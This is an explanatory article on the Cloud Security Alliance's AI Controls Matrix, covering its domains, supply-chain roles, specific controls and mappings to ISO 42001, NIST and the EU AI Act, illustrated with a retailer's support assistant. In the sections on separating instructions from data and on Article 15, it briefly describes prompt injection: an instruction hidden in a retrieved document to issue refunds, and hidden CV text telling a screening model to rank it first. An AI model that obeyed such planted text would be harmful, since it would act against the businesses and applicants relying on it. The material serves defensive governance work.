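# The Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix

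## What the AI Controls Matrix contains and where it came from

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a free catalogue of security and governance controls for AI systems that run in the cloud. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, published the first version in July 2025. The current one, version 1.1 of June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Organisations use the matrix to decide which safeguards an AI service needs, to question suppliers, and to prepare for an assessment under STAR for AI, the CSA's assurance programme. Use of the matrix is voluntary.

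A control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and can demonstrate to others, such as encrypting stored data or rehearsing its outage plan every year. A control framework gathers these safeguards into one numbered list, so that buyers, suppliers and auditors can refer to the same safeguard by number. The CSA calls each item a "control objective", or "control" for short. Each control specifies what must be in place and leaves most of the engineering to the organisation.

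The CSA is a not-for-profit organisation, not a regulator. Practitioners, corporations and associations lead it, and it offers research, training, certification and products, according to its launch release for the AICM (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). It also runs the programme through which companies show that they meet its catalogues, so it has an interest in the catalogues being widely adopted, and its announcements need reading with that in mind. In the launch release, its chief executive, Jim Reavis, called the matrix "the new gold standard for responsible AI governance".

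### From cloud services to AI

The AICM grew out of the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), which the CSA introduced in 2010. When a company rents computing from a cloud provider, the provider is responsible for some safeguards, such as locks on the data centre, and the customer for others, such as deciding which employees may log in. A safeguard is missed if each side assumes the other has handled it. According to the CSA's *Cloud Controls Matrix* page, the CCM lists the safeguards and gives guidance on which party should implement each one, and assessors use it to examine cloud services systematically.

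An AI service needs locked buildings and managed passwords like any other, but those safeguards do not cover every risk to a model. Catteddu (2025), in *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, names model manipulation, data poisoning, algorithmic bias and weaknesses in the AI supply chain as risks for which traditional security frameworks are insufficient. Data poisoning is perhaps the clearest example. An attacker who adds misleading examples to the training data changes what the model learns. Encryption and access control will then protect the corrupted data without detecting the corruption, and a conventional audit may also miss it.

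AI services also involve more parties than a cloud host and a customer. One company may have trained the model, another may run a platform around it, and a third may have built the application. The CSA therefore divides responsibility for the AICM's controls among five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider.

### Version history

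The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released version 1.0 on 10 July 2025 with 243 controls, a questionnaire and mappings (control-by-control comparisons) to one German and one American framework. The CSA's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) followed on 22 October, with guidance on implementing and auditing each control. The version 1 download, which the CSA last updated on 30 October, also contains mappings to the EU AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, according to the CSA's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025).

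Meanwhile, the CSA revised the parent catalogue, releasing *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) on 27 January 2026. The new version has 207 controls, up from 197. According to Skoutaris (2025) in *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*, eleven of them are new, on subjects that include removing sensitive data from logs, threat modelling, and a bill of materials listing a service's components.

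Version 1.1 of the AICM, released on 22 June 2026, realigned it with the CCM. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) describes it as a superset of CCM v4.1, meaning that it includes every CCM control. The total number of AICM controls still rose by only four, from 243 to 247, probably because the AICM already covered some of the CCM's new subjects. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which lists every control in an earlier release, includes both threat modelling and a service bill of materials.

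The numbering seems to have changed in the process. The service bill of materials is STA-16 in that older listing, but Bregkou calls it STA-09. A control number cited in a contract or supplier questionnaire may therefore be ambiguous without the version.

The Cloud Security Alliance has announced a further extension, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, with support from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. It will address scenarios such as loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), the CSA planned to draft the control language between June and September 2026 and develop ways of validating it by December. Pilot assessments were to follow in the first half of 2027, and the first public registry entries in the second half. Drafting was due to start only in the month when version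 1.1 appeared, so a supplier's assessment against the 247 controls should not be taken as covering the annex.

### The 18 domains

Each domain groups the controls on one subject and has a letter code that begins its control numbers. The counts below are for version 1.0.3 and total 243 controls.

| Code | Domain | Controls (v1.0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A&A | Audit and Assurance | 6 |
| AIS | Application and Interface Security | 15 |
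| BCR | Business Continuity Management and Operational Resilience | 11 |
| CCC | Change Control and Configuration Management | 9 |
| CEK | Cryptography, Encryption and Key Management | 21 |
| DCS | Datacenter Security | 15 |
| DSP | Data Security and Privacy Lifecycle Management | 24 |
| GRC | Governance, Risk and Compliance | 15 |
| HRS | Human Resources | 15 |
| IAM | Identity and Access Management | 19 |
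| IPY | Interoperability and Portability | 4 |
| I&S | Infrastructure Security | 9 |
| LOG | Logging and Monitoring | 15 |
| MDS | Model Security | 13 |
| SEF | Security Incident Management, E-Discovery and Cloud Forensics | 9 |
| STA | Supply Chain Management, Transparency and Accountability | 16 |
| TVM | Threat and Vulnerability Management | 13 |
| UEM | Universal Endpoint Management | 14 |

Seventeen of these domains derive from the CCM. The CSA renamed one of them from Infrastructure and Virtualization Security (IVS) to Infrastructure Security (I&S) but kept its scope. Model Security is the only domain without a counterpart in the CCM. Its 13 controls cover areas such as securing the training pipeline, scanning model files for malicious content, resisting adversarial attacks, and signing models so that recipients can verify their origin.

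Model Security has been one of the matrix's 18 domains since version 1.0. Catteddu (2025), *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, the article with which the CSA presented that version in July 2025, names the domain, and the listing of version 1.0.3 includes all 13 of its controls. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* wrongly lists it among the changes in version 1.1. The mistake is understandable, because the CSA's own article on version 1.1 describes the domain under the heading "What's New", although the same passage states that it dates from version 1.0. For a buyer, this means that a supplier who completed a full assessment against version 1.0 has already had to deal with model security.

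The number of controls in a domain is a poor guide to its importance. Encryption has more controls than Model Security (21 versus 13) largely because the CSA has a separate control for each step in the life of an encryption key, such as generation, rotation, revocation and destruction.

Other domains besides Model Security also contain AI-specific controls. If version 1.1 contains all 207 controls of CCM v4.1, 40 of its 247 controls have no equivalent there, and only 13 of those 40 belong to Model Security. The other 27 are in domains with familiar names. For example, Application and Interface Security has controls on sandboxing and the security boundaries of AI agents. Governance, Risk and Compliance covers bias, explainability and human supervision, and Data Security has a control on poisoning. If a team assigns the Model Security controls to its machine-learning engineers and the rest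 to its existing cloud security staff, the cloud security staff will get most of the new work and may not expect it.

### Reading a row of the spreadsheet

The matrix is a spreadsheet with one control per row. The rest of the package consists of the AI-CAIQ (a questionnaire of 320 questions), implementation guidelines, auditing guidelines and the mappings. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance added a machine-readable version, the *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026).

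Each row starts with the domain, the title, the control number and the specification, which is the statement an organisation must satisfy. Five kinds of descriptive information follow, which the CSA calls pillars. Catteddu lists the possible entries.

| Column | What it records | Possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | Whether the control concerns AI, cloud services or both | AI-specific; AI and cloud-related; cloud-specific |
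| Applicability and ownership | Who is responsible for it | One or more of the roles in the AI supply chain, alone or shared |
| Architectural relevance | Which part of the technology it concerns | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data |
| Lifecycle relevance | When it applies | Preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, service retirement |
| Threat category | Which danger it addresses | Nine categories, from model manipulation to loss of governance |

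The nine threat categories are model manipulation, data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure, model theft, failure or malfunction of the model or service, insecure supply chains, insecure apps and plugins, denial of service, and loss of governance or compliance. Not all of them involve an attacker. According to a guide to the matrix by ReversingLabs, a software security company, the malfunction category covers software bugs, hardware failures and hallucinations, and data poisoning includes accidental corruption of training data as well as sabotage.

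The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) specifies A&A-02, Independent Assessments, in a single sentence: "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." This requires independence and sets a minimum frequency, but it does not name the standards. The organisation chooses them, so two suppliers could both satisfy A&A-02 with assessments of very different depth.

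A&A-02 fits the shared group of controls because an ordinary cloud service needs outside assessment as much as a model does. The guidelines apply it to model providers, orchestrated service providers and application providers, and each has to arrange an assessment of the components, processes and data it is responsible for. An application provider therefore cannot meet the control by citing an audit of the company that trained the model.

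The architectural entry for such a control should also be broad, because an assessor may have to examine anything from the building to the training data. By contrast, DCS-13, which covers environmental systems in data centres, clearly belongs to the physical layer. An assessment before launch does not cover the whole lifecycle, because assessments are repeated annually and the guidelines call for another after any significant change. The closest threat category is loss of governance or compliance. An audit may well reveal that an organization has no checks for poisoning attacks, but it will not stop an attack.

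Those readings follow from the wording of the control and its guidelines. For a contract or a formal division of responsibilities, the spreadsheet's entries are the ones to copy.

### How many of the controls are specific to AI

The control type column shows which controls concern AI alone. In *Enhancing Trust in AI*, an article for the audit firm Coalfire, Taylor (2025) counts 37 AI-specific controls in version 1.0, 183 that apply to both AI and cloud services, and 22 that concern only the cloud. These figures add up to 242, one short of the 243 controls in that version. The CSA's articles introducing versions 1.0 and 1.1 do not give a count for each type, so they do not show where the missing control belongs. The discrepancy hardly affects the proportions, which are about 15 per cent AI-specific, 76 per cent shared and 9 per cent cloud-only. Readers can get an exact count, or one for version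 1.1, by filtering the type column of the spreadsheet.

A control's type describes its subject rather than the catalogue it came from, so the 37 AI-specific controls do not correspond exactly to the controls added to the CCM. Bregkou describes even the Model Security domain as a mixture of "AI-specific and AI related controls".

A "shared" control may also need further work before an existing cloud version of it covers AI. A&A-01 requires an organisation to maintain audit policies and review them at least once a year, which any company with a mature cloud security programme probably does already. For a model provider, though, the implementation guidelines extend those policies to the selection of training data and the design, training and validation of the model. A cloud provider that moves into AI may find that its audit policy meets the wording of the specification but doesn't cover the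 model at all.

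## Choosing and implementing controls for an AI system

The CSA's process has four steps, which Bregkou lists as scope, select, implement and assess. An organisation identifies the AI systems it needs to protect, chooses the controls that fit its role and systems, and puts them in place using the implementation guidelines. It then checks the result with the AI-CAIQ.

To illustrate the first three steps, suppose a retailer builds an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about orders, deliveries and returns. The assistant uses a language model that another firm trained and runs, which the retailer accesses over the internet. The retailer's own software runs on servers rented from a public cloud company. When a shopper asks a question, this software searches the retailer's manuals and policy documents and sends the most relevant passages to the model along with the question, a technique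 called retrieval. The assistant can also look up orders and issue small refunds.

### Scoping the system

The scope has to include everything that can change what the assistant says or does: the model, the system prompt (the retailer's standing instructions), the search software, the document store, the order and refund functions, the chat window and the logs.

The document store is the easiest part to overlook, because it existed before the assistant and somebody has probably already secured it as ordinary storage. But its contents now reach the model, so if it includes product reviews or attachments that shoppers upload, outsiders can add text to what the model reads.

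### The five roles

Next, the retailer works out which roles it holds. The definitions in the table come from the download page for version 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025).

| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes foundation models or fine-tuned models | The firm that trained the model |
| Orchestrated service provider | Provides the platform that connects models to an organisation's systems and governs their use | Arguably the retailer, which wrote its own retrieval software |
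| Application provider | Builds applications for end users on top of models | The retailer |
| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications, and is responsible for controls inside its own organisation | The retailer, as a buyer of the model service |
| Cloud service provider | Delivers the infrastructure on which AI systems run | The public cloud company |

The shoppers have none of these roles, because an AI customer is an organisation that has its own controls to run. If the retailer sold its assistant to other shops, those shops would be AI customers.

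The definitions do not include a rule for an organisation with several roles. Because they describe activities, the sensible reading is that an organisation has the duties of every role whose work it does. The retailer should therefore read three sets of guidelines. If it reads only the set for application providers, it will miss duties for its retrieval software and its purchase of the model.

Roles can also change during a project. If the retailer fine-tunes the model, training it further on past support conversations, it starts to do a model provider's work. Even if the retailer does not "distribute" the result, an attacker could corrupt the training process.

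The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, divides the work differently in its *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The framework has separate categories for data providers and for model serving, which means running a trained model and answering requests to it. The AICM has no separate role for either, so when one company trains a model and a cloud company serves it, they have to settle between themselves who does what.

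### Dividing the work

The matrix relies on a shared security responsibility model (SSRM), a written division of security duties between a supplier and its customers. Under STA-05, an organisation must state who owns each AICM control and whether it applies. In practice, that means listing all 247 controls with an owner for each. The retailer should keep the data-centre controls on its list even though it runs no data centre, and record the cloud company as their owner, along with the evidence that company has supplied.

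The table below divides responsibility for some of the controls in the example. It draws on the guidelines for model providers and on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). The cloud company's duties come from the parts that apply to several roles.

| Control | Model provider | Retailer | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 Training pipeline security | Reviews pipeline code, restricts access, updates dependencies | Not applicable unless it trains or fine-tunes | Shares the protection of credentials and the logging |
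| MDS-07 Model hardening | Strengthens the model against known attacks | Not applicable without access to the model's weights | No shared duty |
| MDS-09 Model signing | Signs the model and verifies signatures | Verifies the signature if it holds the model file | Verifies signatures on models it moves or loads |
| MDS-10 Continuous monitoring | Chooses performance metrics, retrains when needed | Watches for drift, sets alerts, revises prompts | No shared duty |
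| AIS-11 Agent boundaries | Isolates its training environments | Limits what the assistant can reach and do | Sets boundaries for agents in its own services |
| AIS-15 Prompt differentiation | Builds markers into the model's input format | Marks shoppers' messages and retrieved passages | Shares the general policy and testing duties |
| STA-09 Bill of materials | Lists the components of its service | Lists the components of the assistant | Lists the components of its service |

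The retailer also cannot rely solely on its suppliers' audits when it acts as a customer. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an auditor checks whether independent assessments cover the customer's own configuration of the service.

### Protecting the model

The Model Security controls cover training (MDS-01), the model file (MDS-02, 08, 09 and 13), documentation (MDS-03 to 05), attacks on the model (MDS-06 and 07), performance and failure in use (MDS-10 and 11), and the risks of open models (MDS-12).

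MDS-13 requires secure model formats "where applicable". Developers serialize a model, or write it to a file, to store or send it. Some file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so opening a malicious model file can give an attacker control of the machine. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a model provider implements the control by adopting a secure format, such as SafeTensor, and by protecting the model while saving and loading it. Application providers and orchestrated service providers check the format before loading a model into a live system.

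A checksum, a short code calculated from a model file, shows whether the file has changed since someone recorded the code (MDS-08). A digital signature shows who produced the file (MDS-09). Neither detects harmful code that the producer included, so MDS-02 adds scanning for known attacks. Organisations should compare checksums at least once a year or whenever the model changes hands, and verify signatures every time they load the model from storage.

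In the example, the retailer never receives a model file, so it cannot do any of this. Whoever loads the model has to do it, and the retailer can only ask for evidence. If the retailer downloaded an open model and ran it on its rented servers, it would scan the file on arrival and again before deployment. Under MDS-12 it would also verify the model's origin, attack the model with automated tools and observe its behaviour in an isolated environment.

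The main document is the model card, a standard description of a model. Under MDS-04, the model provider's card has twelve parts, including intended use, known limitations, evaluation results, a change log, the structure of the training data and known security weaknesses. The retailer only documents its guardrails and its input and output filters under this control. Under MDS-03 and MDS-05, it also decides whether the model suits its purpose, and it compares the card with how the model actually behaves, both regularly and after every model update.

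MDS-06 concerns adversarial attacks, which are inputs or data designed to make a model behave incorrectly. The model provider tests for them with and without access to the model's internals. The retailer shares the duties of scoring weaknesses by likelihood and impact, reporting at least once a year, and reviewing the model's security at least twice a year.

The guidance on model failure (MDS-11) recommends running several models, weighting them by reliability and taking decisions by quorum, which is probably more than a support assistant needs. Handing the conversation to a member of staff would be a cheaper fallback for the retailer and fits the continuity guidance on failing gracefully.

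### Training data and retrieved documents

DSP-24 requires "training-data differentiation and relevance to the intended use of the AI Model". It addresses poor quality more than attacks, because a model trained on unsuitable or narrow data will perform poorly in use. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an application provider implements it by collecting only data related to the task, covering unusual cases as well as common ones, and telling the model provider when real performance does not match the assumptions made in training. The specification does not define "differentiation", but the advice on unusual cases suggests it means variety.

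The retailer did not train the model, so its supplier is responsible for most of DSP-24. The retailer can still define the assistant's purpose in writing, ask whether the training data suited that purpose, and report failures. For example, if shoppers often ask about warranty law and the model often gets it wrong, the retailer should tell the model provider.

The retailer's documents are not training data, because the model reads them only when it answers a question. But DSP-23 covers "training, fine-tuning or augmentation data", and "augmentation" probably includes retrieved documents. The control requires regular consistency checks, a record of versions and restrictions on unauthorised changes. DSP-23 may matter more than DSP-24 for this assistant, since an out-of-date returns policy will produce wrong answers however well the supplier trained the model.

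### Separating instructions from data

A language model receives its system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved passages as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in a document, such as an order to refund every purchase, in the hope that the model will treat it as a command. AIS-15 is the control that most directly addresses prompt injection. It requires mechanisms that let the model clearly distinguish users' instructions from data and from system instructions.

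Responsibilities under AIS-15 differ by role. The model provider builds border strings, which mark where one kind of text ends and another begins, into the model's input format. The orchestrated service provider tags inputs that pass between components, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*. The application provider tags what users type and puts it into standard templates. Under the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the customer checks the providers' mechanisms through audits or requests for documentation.

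The specific advice for application providers concerns users' messages, but in a retrieval system the dangerous instruction may come from a document. A retailer that followed only that advice could label every shopper's message and leave the retrieved passages unmarked. The specification itself covers data, so the retailer needs to mark those passages too.

Markers alone are weak evidence of success, because a model can still follow an instruction inside text marked as data. A record of how often the model followed instructions in test attacks, including some planted in documents, would be better evidence. The general guidance calls for such tests and for logs of misinterpreted instructions.

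### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. The assistant becomes an agent once it can issue refunds. The full text of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents". These boundaries limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it.

Under the guidance for all roles, organisations should define boundaries for each agent according to its access rights, the sensitivity of the data and the environment it runs in, then try to break them with penetration tests. For the retailer, this could mean that the assistant can open only the logged-in shopper's orders, and that the refund system itself rejects any amount above a fixed limit. A limit written only into the system prompt would be weak, because a successful prompt injection could override it.

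The role-specific advice is less helpful. Application providers are advised to add prompt filtering and rate limits to the user interface, which would not stop an instruction hidden in a document. The advice for model providers is about isolating training environments and barely covers agents. The strongest advice, for orchestrated service providers, is to set automatic rules that block any workload that breaches a boundary, log the violation and raise an alert. The retailer has reason to follow this advice whether or not it accepts that role. AIS-13, on sandboxing, complements AIS-11 by isolating the tools and plugins that an agent uses.

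### Bills of materials and contracts

STA-09 addresses the insecure supply chain by requiring a bill of materials for the service, reviewed at least annually or after significant changes. Without one, an organisation may not know which of its services are affected when researchers find a flaw in a software library or a supplier withdraws a model.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the list should cover software, data sources, libraries, models, services and infrastructure, with their versions, sources, licences and third-party dependencies. The retailer's list would include the search software, the document collections, the chat window's code libraries, the exact model version and the address its software uses to reach the model. The control requires a process for keeping the list up to date, so a list compiled once for a buyer would not meet it. The guidance also links the list to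 vulnerability scans and incident response.

Contracts make the division of work enforceable. STA-11 lists terms that service agreements must contain, including security requirements, change management, incident communication, the right to audit and arrangements for ending the service. STA-14 requires suppliers to meet the relevant standards, and under its guidance, application providers should pass their customers' legal requirements on to the model provider. A small retailer that buys on a large supplier's standard terms may be unable to negotiate all of these terms. It should then record which ones it could not obtain and decide whether to accept the risk.

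### Bias, explainability and human supervision

The CSA presents the matrix as a foundation for "trustworthy AI". Six governance controls, which go beyond security in the usual sense, provide much of the support for that description.

| Control | What the specification requires | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| GRC-10 AI impact assessment | A process and criteria for regularly evaluating ethical, societal, operational, legal and security impacts | Which impacts are unacceptable |
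| GRC-11 Bias and fairness assessment | Regular evaluation of systems, models, datasets and algorithms | How to measure bias and how much to tolerate |
| GRC-12 Ethics committee | A committee that reviews AI applications | Which ethical standards and values it applies |
| GRC-13 Explainability requirement | A documented statement of how explainable the service needs to be | The degree required |
| GRC-14 Explainability evaluation | An evaluation of how explainable it is, including limitations | What to do if it falls short |
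| GRC-15 Human supervision | Processes and technical measures for human oversight and control | Which decisions need a person, where the law does not settle it |

These controls mostly require an organisation to examine a question and document its answer. They do not set a standard of fairness or explainability that the system has to reach. The retailer could find that its assistant resolves 80 per cent of complaints in English and 60 per cent of those in Spanish, record the difference, judge it tolerable and still arguably meet GRC-11. This design is defensible, since a single limit could hardly suit both a shopping assistant and a system that assesses loan applications. But it means a buyer who cares about bias has to ask for the measurements.

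The guidance refers to the standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 for impact assessments and recommends doing one before deploying a system that handles sensitive data, affects individuals or operates in a high-risk setting. This recommendation covers the retailer's assistant because its refund decisions affect individuals.

The explainability guidance fits this kind of system less well. It suggests techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. These are easier to apply to a credit score than to a paragraph of advice. Showing shoppers the policy passage behind an answer would probably help them more, although it would show only what the model received, not why the model answered as it did. The guidance under GRC-14 mainly covers disclosure, such as model cards and notices that AI is in use, and contains little on how to evaluate an explanation.

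The guidelines on human supervision are more concrete. They call for human approval of high-impact decisions, reviewers who can halt the system, and a log of every override and the reason for it. The retailer could require staff to approve large refunds, let shoppers appeal to a person, and give the support manager a switch that disables refunds.

### Where implementation goes wrong

Some controls can be missed because it is unclear which of two parties is responsible for them. Suppose the model provider tests a new version of its model for general performance and releases it, and the retailer assumes that this testing is enough. But the new version interprets the retailer's system prompt differently and begins to promise refunds that the policy does not allow. Both companies did some testing, but neither tested the new model with the retailer's prompt. Under the guidance for STA-05, application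 providers should separate responsibility for components from responsibility for the whole system. In this case, the retailer needs a named person responsible for the combined system, a contract that requires advance notice of model changes, and its own tests to run before it switches.

An organisation can also write policies without building anything. The general guidance for AIS-12 to AIS-15 follows the same six steps: set the policy's scope, assign roles, document procedures, review them, train staff and check quality. Only the last step deals mainly with testing the system. A retailer could write a policy on prompt injection, train its developers and hold an annual review while its software still joined shoppers' messages and documents into one unmarked block of text. That would not satisfy AIS-15, whose specification requires working mechanisms. Organisations should check their controls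 against the specification, because the guidelines are only recommendations.

Missing thresholds cause trouble even for a careful team. The guidance for MDS-05 and GRC-11 mentions thresholds without giving any, and MDS-10 calls for alerts on "significant deviations". The figures in the Model Security guidance are mostly review intervals. The organisation has to set its own thresholds, preferably before it sees its test results. For example, the retailer could decide not to release a new version if any of 500 test attacks triggers an unauthorised refund.

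### The quality of the guidelines

In *AICM Implementation Guidelines*, the Cloud Security Alliance invited public peer review of the draft to check its practicality and "Real-World Relevance". Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a practitioner's newsletter review of version 1.0, calls the wider matrix "a robust and coherent approach" and compares its division of ownership to the older model for cloud services. This praise does not extend to the role-specific guidelines, which the first release did not yet include.

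Those guidelines sometimes lack advice specific to a role. For A&A-02, on independent assessments, the sections for model providers and application providers repeat the text for all providers. The same is true of the MDS-13 section for application providers and the AIS-11 section for AI customers.

Some errors could mislead readers. In STA-02, the specification uses SSRM for the shared security responsibility model, but the guidance expands it as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management". A team that followed the guidance could write a policy on supplier risk without dividing up the security duties. The guidance for STA-11 repeatedly refers to the contract terms as "STA-10" provisions, probably a leftover from earlier numbering. Under MDS-11, application providers are told to address failures "in the next model training", which the retailer cannot do because it does not train the model.

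## Using the mappings to ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act

An organisation that adopts the AICM often has other rules or standards to meet. The CSA's mappings compare the matrix with five such documents. They can save a good deal of work but are easy to misread, because their figures measure how much of the AICM each document covers, not how much of a law or standard an AICM user has met.

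### The documents

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it. It dates from late 2023 and was the first international standard of its kind, according to *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025), an article by Schellman, which offers ISO 42001 services.

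The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to identify, measure and manage AI risks. Its use is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations against it. A 2024 companion document, NIST AI 600-1, applies the framework to generative AI. The version 1 download listed a mapping to AI 600-1 only. Virtualization Review reported that the CSA combined the two documents in one mapping for version 1.1, so grades from the older file may differ from the current ones.

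The EU AI Act is a law, and companies within its scope must comply with it whatever framework they use. It bans some practices, sets rules for general-purpose AI models such as large language models, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples. The retailer's shopping assistant from the previous section is probably not high-risk.

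The other two mappings, to BSI AIC4 and AIUC-1, are useful for comparison. BSI AIC4 is the German Federal Office for Information Security's catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. AIUC-1 is a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents.

### How the CSA makes a mapping

The CSA published a mapping method in its *CCM Mapping Methodology* (2018). A 2022 CSA workbook comparing the older CCM with the security standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 shows the steps. For each CCM control, reviewers look for matching passages in the standards, grade the match, explain what is missing, and write a "compensating control", the extra requirement that would close the gap. The workbook has columns for a first and a second review and includes a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

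The mappings use three grades: no gap, partial gap and full gap. For example, AICM control A&A-02 requires independent assessments at least once a year. A document with the same requirement would leave no gap, one that required assessments but set no frequency would leave a partial gap, and one that didn't address the subject would leave a full gap.

Many cases are less clear than this, and two careful reviewers could grade them differently, so the written justification is more useful than the grade. The CSA opened several of its draft mappings to public comment, including the one for the AI Act in July and August 2025.

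### The version 1.1 results

Bregkou's article on version 1.1 gives the totals for all 247 controls, along with a star rating for each document's alignment with the AICM.

| Document | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | CSA rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) | 5 stars |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) | 4 stars |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) | 4 stars |
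| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) | 3 stars |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) | 2 stars |

Every row adds up to 247. For example, the AI Act fully covers 50 AICM controls, partly covers 112 and does not cover 85.

The CSA's stated aims confirm this direction. The CSA's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) aims to help professionals understand how the Act "supports — or fails to address" controls that the AICM recommends. The CSA's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* (2025) likewise aims to help organisations that already hold an AIUC-1 certificate meet the AICM.

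The share of AICM controls that match a law can differ widely from the share of the law that the AICM covers. Suppose a law's only requirement is to keep logs, and one AICM control matches it exactly. The mapping would show 246 full gaps, yet an AICM user would have met the whole law. If another law repeated all 247 AICM controls and added 500 other duties, its mapping would show no gaps, but the user would still have 500 duties to meet. A supplier that adds the first two figures in the AI Act's row and advertises "66 per cent coverage of the AI Act" is therefore mistaken, because the figure is a share of AICM controls, not of the Act's requirements.

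Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, starts from the law instead, dividing the Act into 31 items and comparing them with another catalogue, the AI Adoption Controls Framework. Saxton finds that the framework's controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and that one is out of scope. This is one author's reading of his own framework, drafted with AI assistance, but it addresses the question a company with legal duties would ask, which is how far the controls meet the law's requirements.

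The CSA's mapping file compares each AICM control with specific articles, recitals and annexes of the EU AI Act. Users can list the articles that apply to them, search the mapping for each one, and note any that have no matching control, since those need separate work. Matches that rest only on a recital deserve less weight, because recitals explain a law's purpose but do not impose duties.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves to examine

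Suppose the firm that trained the retailer's model holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and now wants to meet the AICM. The mapping shows no gap for 145 controls, which leaves up to 102 to examine, 97 with partial gaps and five with full gaps. The firm might start with the five, which the standard does not cover. For the other 97, it can compare its existing safeguards with the missing element listed in each row. Another party, such as the cloud company that runs the data centre, will be responsible for some of the 102, and the firm may already have met others for reasons unrelated to the standard.

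The 145 controls marked "No gap" also need a check, because the label means only that the text of ISO/IEC 42001 covers them. The standard lets an organisation exclude some of its listed controls with justification, and a certificate applies only to activities within its stated scope. The retailer should therefore ask whether that scope includes the model service it buys, and which controls the firm excluded.

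The CSA may also have given ISO/IEC 42001 credit for what other standards cover. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025), the draft for public comment, compared the AICM with ISO 42001 "complemented by ISO 27001 and 27002". Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, describes the final version slightly differently, as referring to those two standards where they may close partial gaps.

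The totals suggest that the credit was generous either way. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI and contains little on encryption keys or locked server rooms. The encryption, data centre and endpoint domains had 50 controls between them in version 1.0.3, yet the mapping has only five full gaps. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 27001 may therefore have more than 102 controls to examine. It should find the rows that cite the security standards before relying on those rows' grades.

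The mapping is less suited to preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Schellman recommends using the AICM to track compliance with the standard and to build internal audit checklists, but a checklist built from AICM controls will miss any clause that has no matching control. The checklist should therefore start from the standard itself, and the AICM can supply practical safeguards for the standard's broad requirements.

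### Tracing one duty under the AI Act

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applications, using another firm's language model, and sells it to a retailer. The EU AI Act treats this use as high-risk. The software company is an "application provider" under the AICM, but under the Act it is the "provider" of the high-risk system and has most of the duties. The retailer is an "AI customer" under the AICM and a "deployer" under the Act. The firm that trained the model is the AICM's "model provider", so a contract that says only "provider" could refer to either that firm or the software company.

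Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its cybersecurity provisions list several kinds of attack and weakness that providers must address where appropriate. The table pairs these with AICM controls based on the wording of each. The CSA's own pairings are in its mapping file.

| Problem named in Article 15 | AICM controls that help | What the software company still has to do |
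|---|---|---|
| Manipulated training data or pre-trained components | DSP-23, MDS-01, MDS-02, MDS-09 | Obtain evidence for the exact model version in its tool |
| Inputs designed to make the model err | MDS-06, AIS-15 | Test the tool with manipulated applications and justify the pass mark |
| Attacks on confidentiality | AIS-11 and controls tagged for data disclosure or model theft | Check that one employer cannot retrieve another's applicants |
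| Flaws in the model | MDS-05, MDS-10, MDS-11 | Decide which failures could harm applicants, and plan for them |

An applicant could hide white text in a CV instructing the screening model to rank it first. AIS-15 addresses this kind of prompt injection. Article 15 of the EU AI Act goes further and requires a level of security "appropriate" to the tool's purpose. The AICM sets no threshold for this, so the company has to choose one and justify it.

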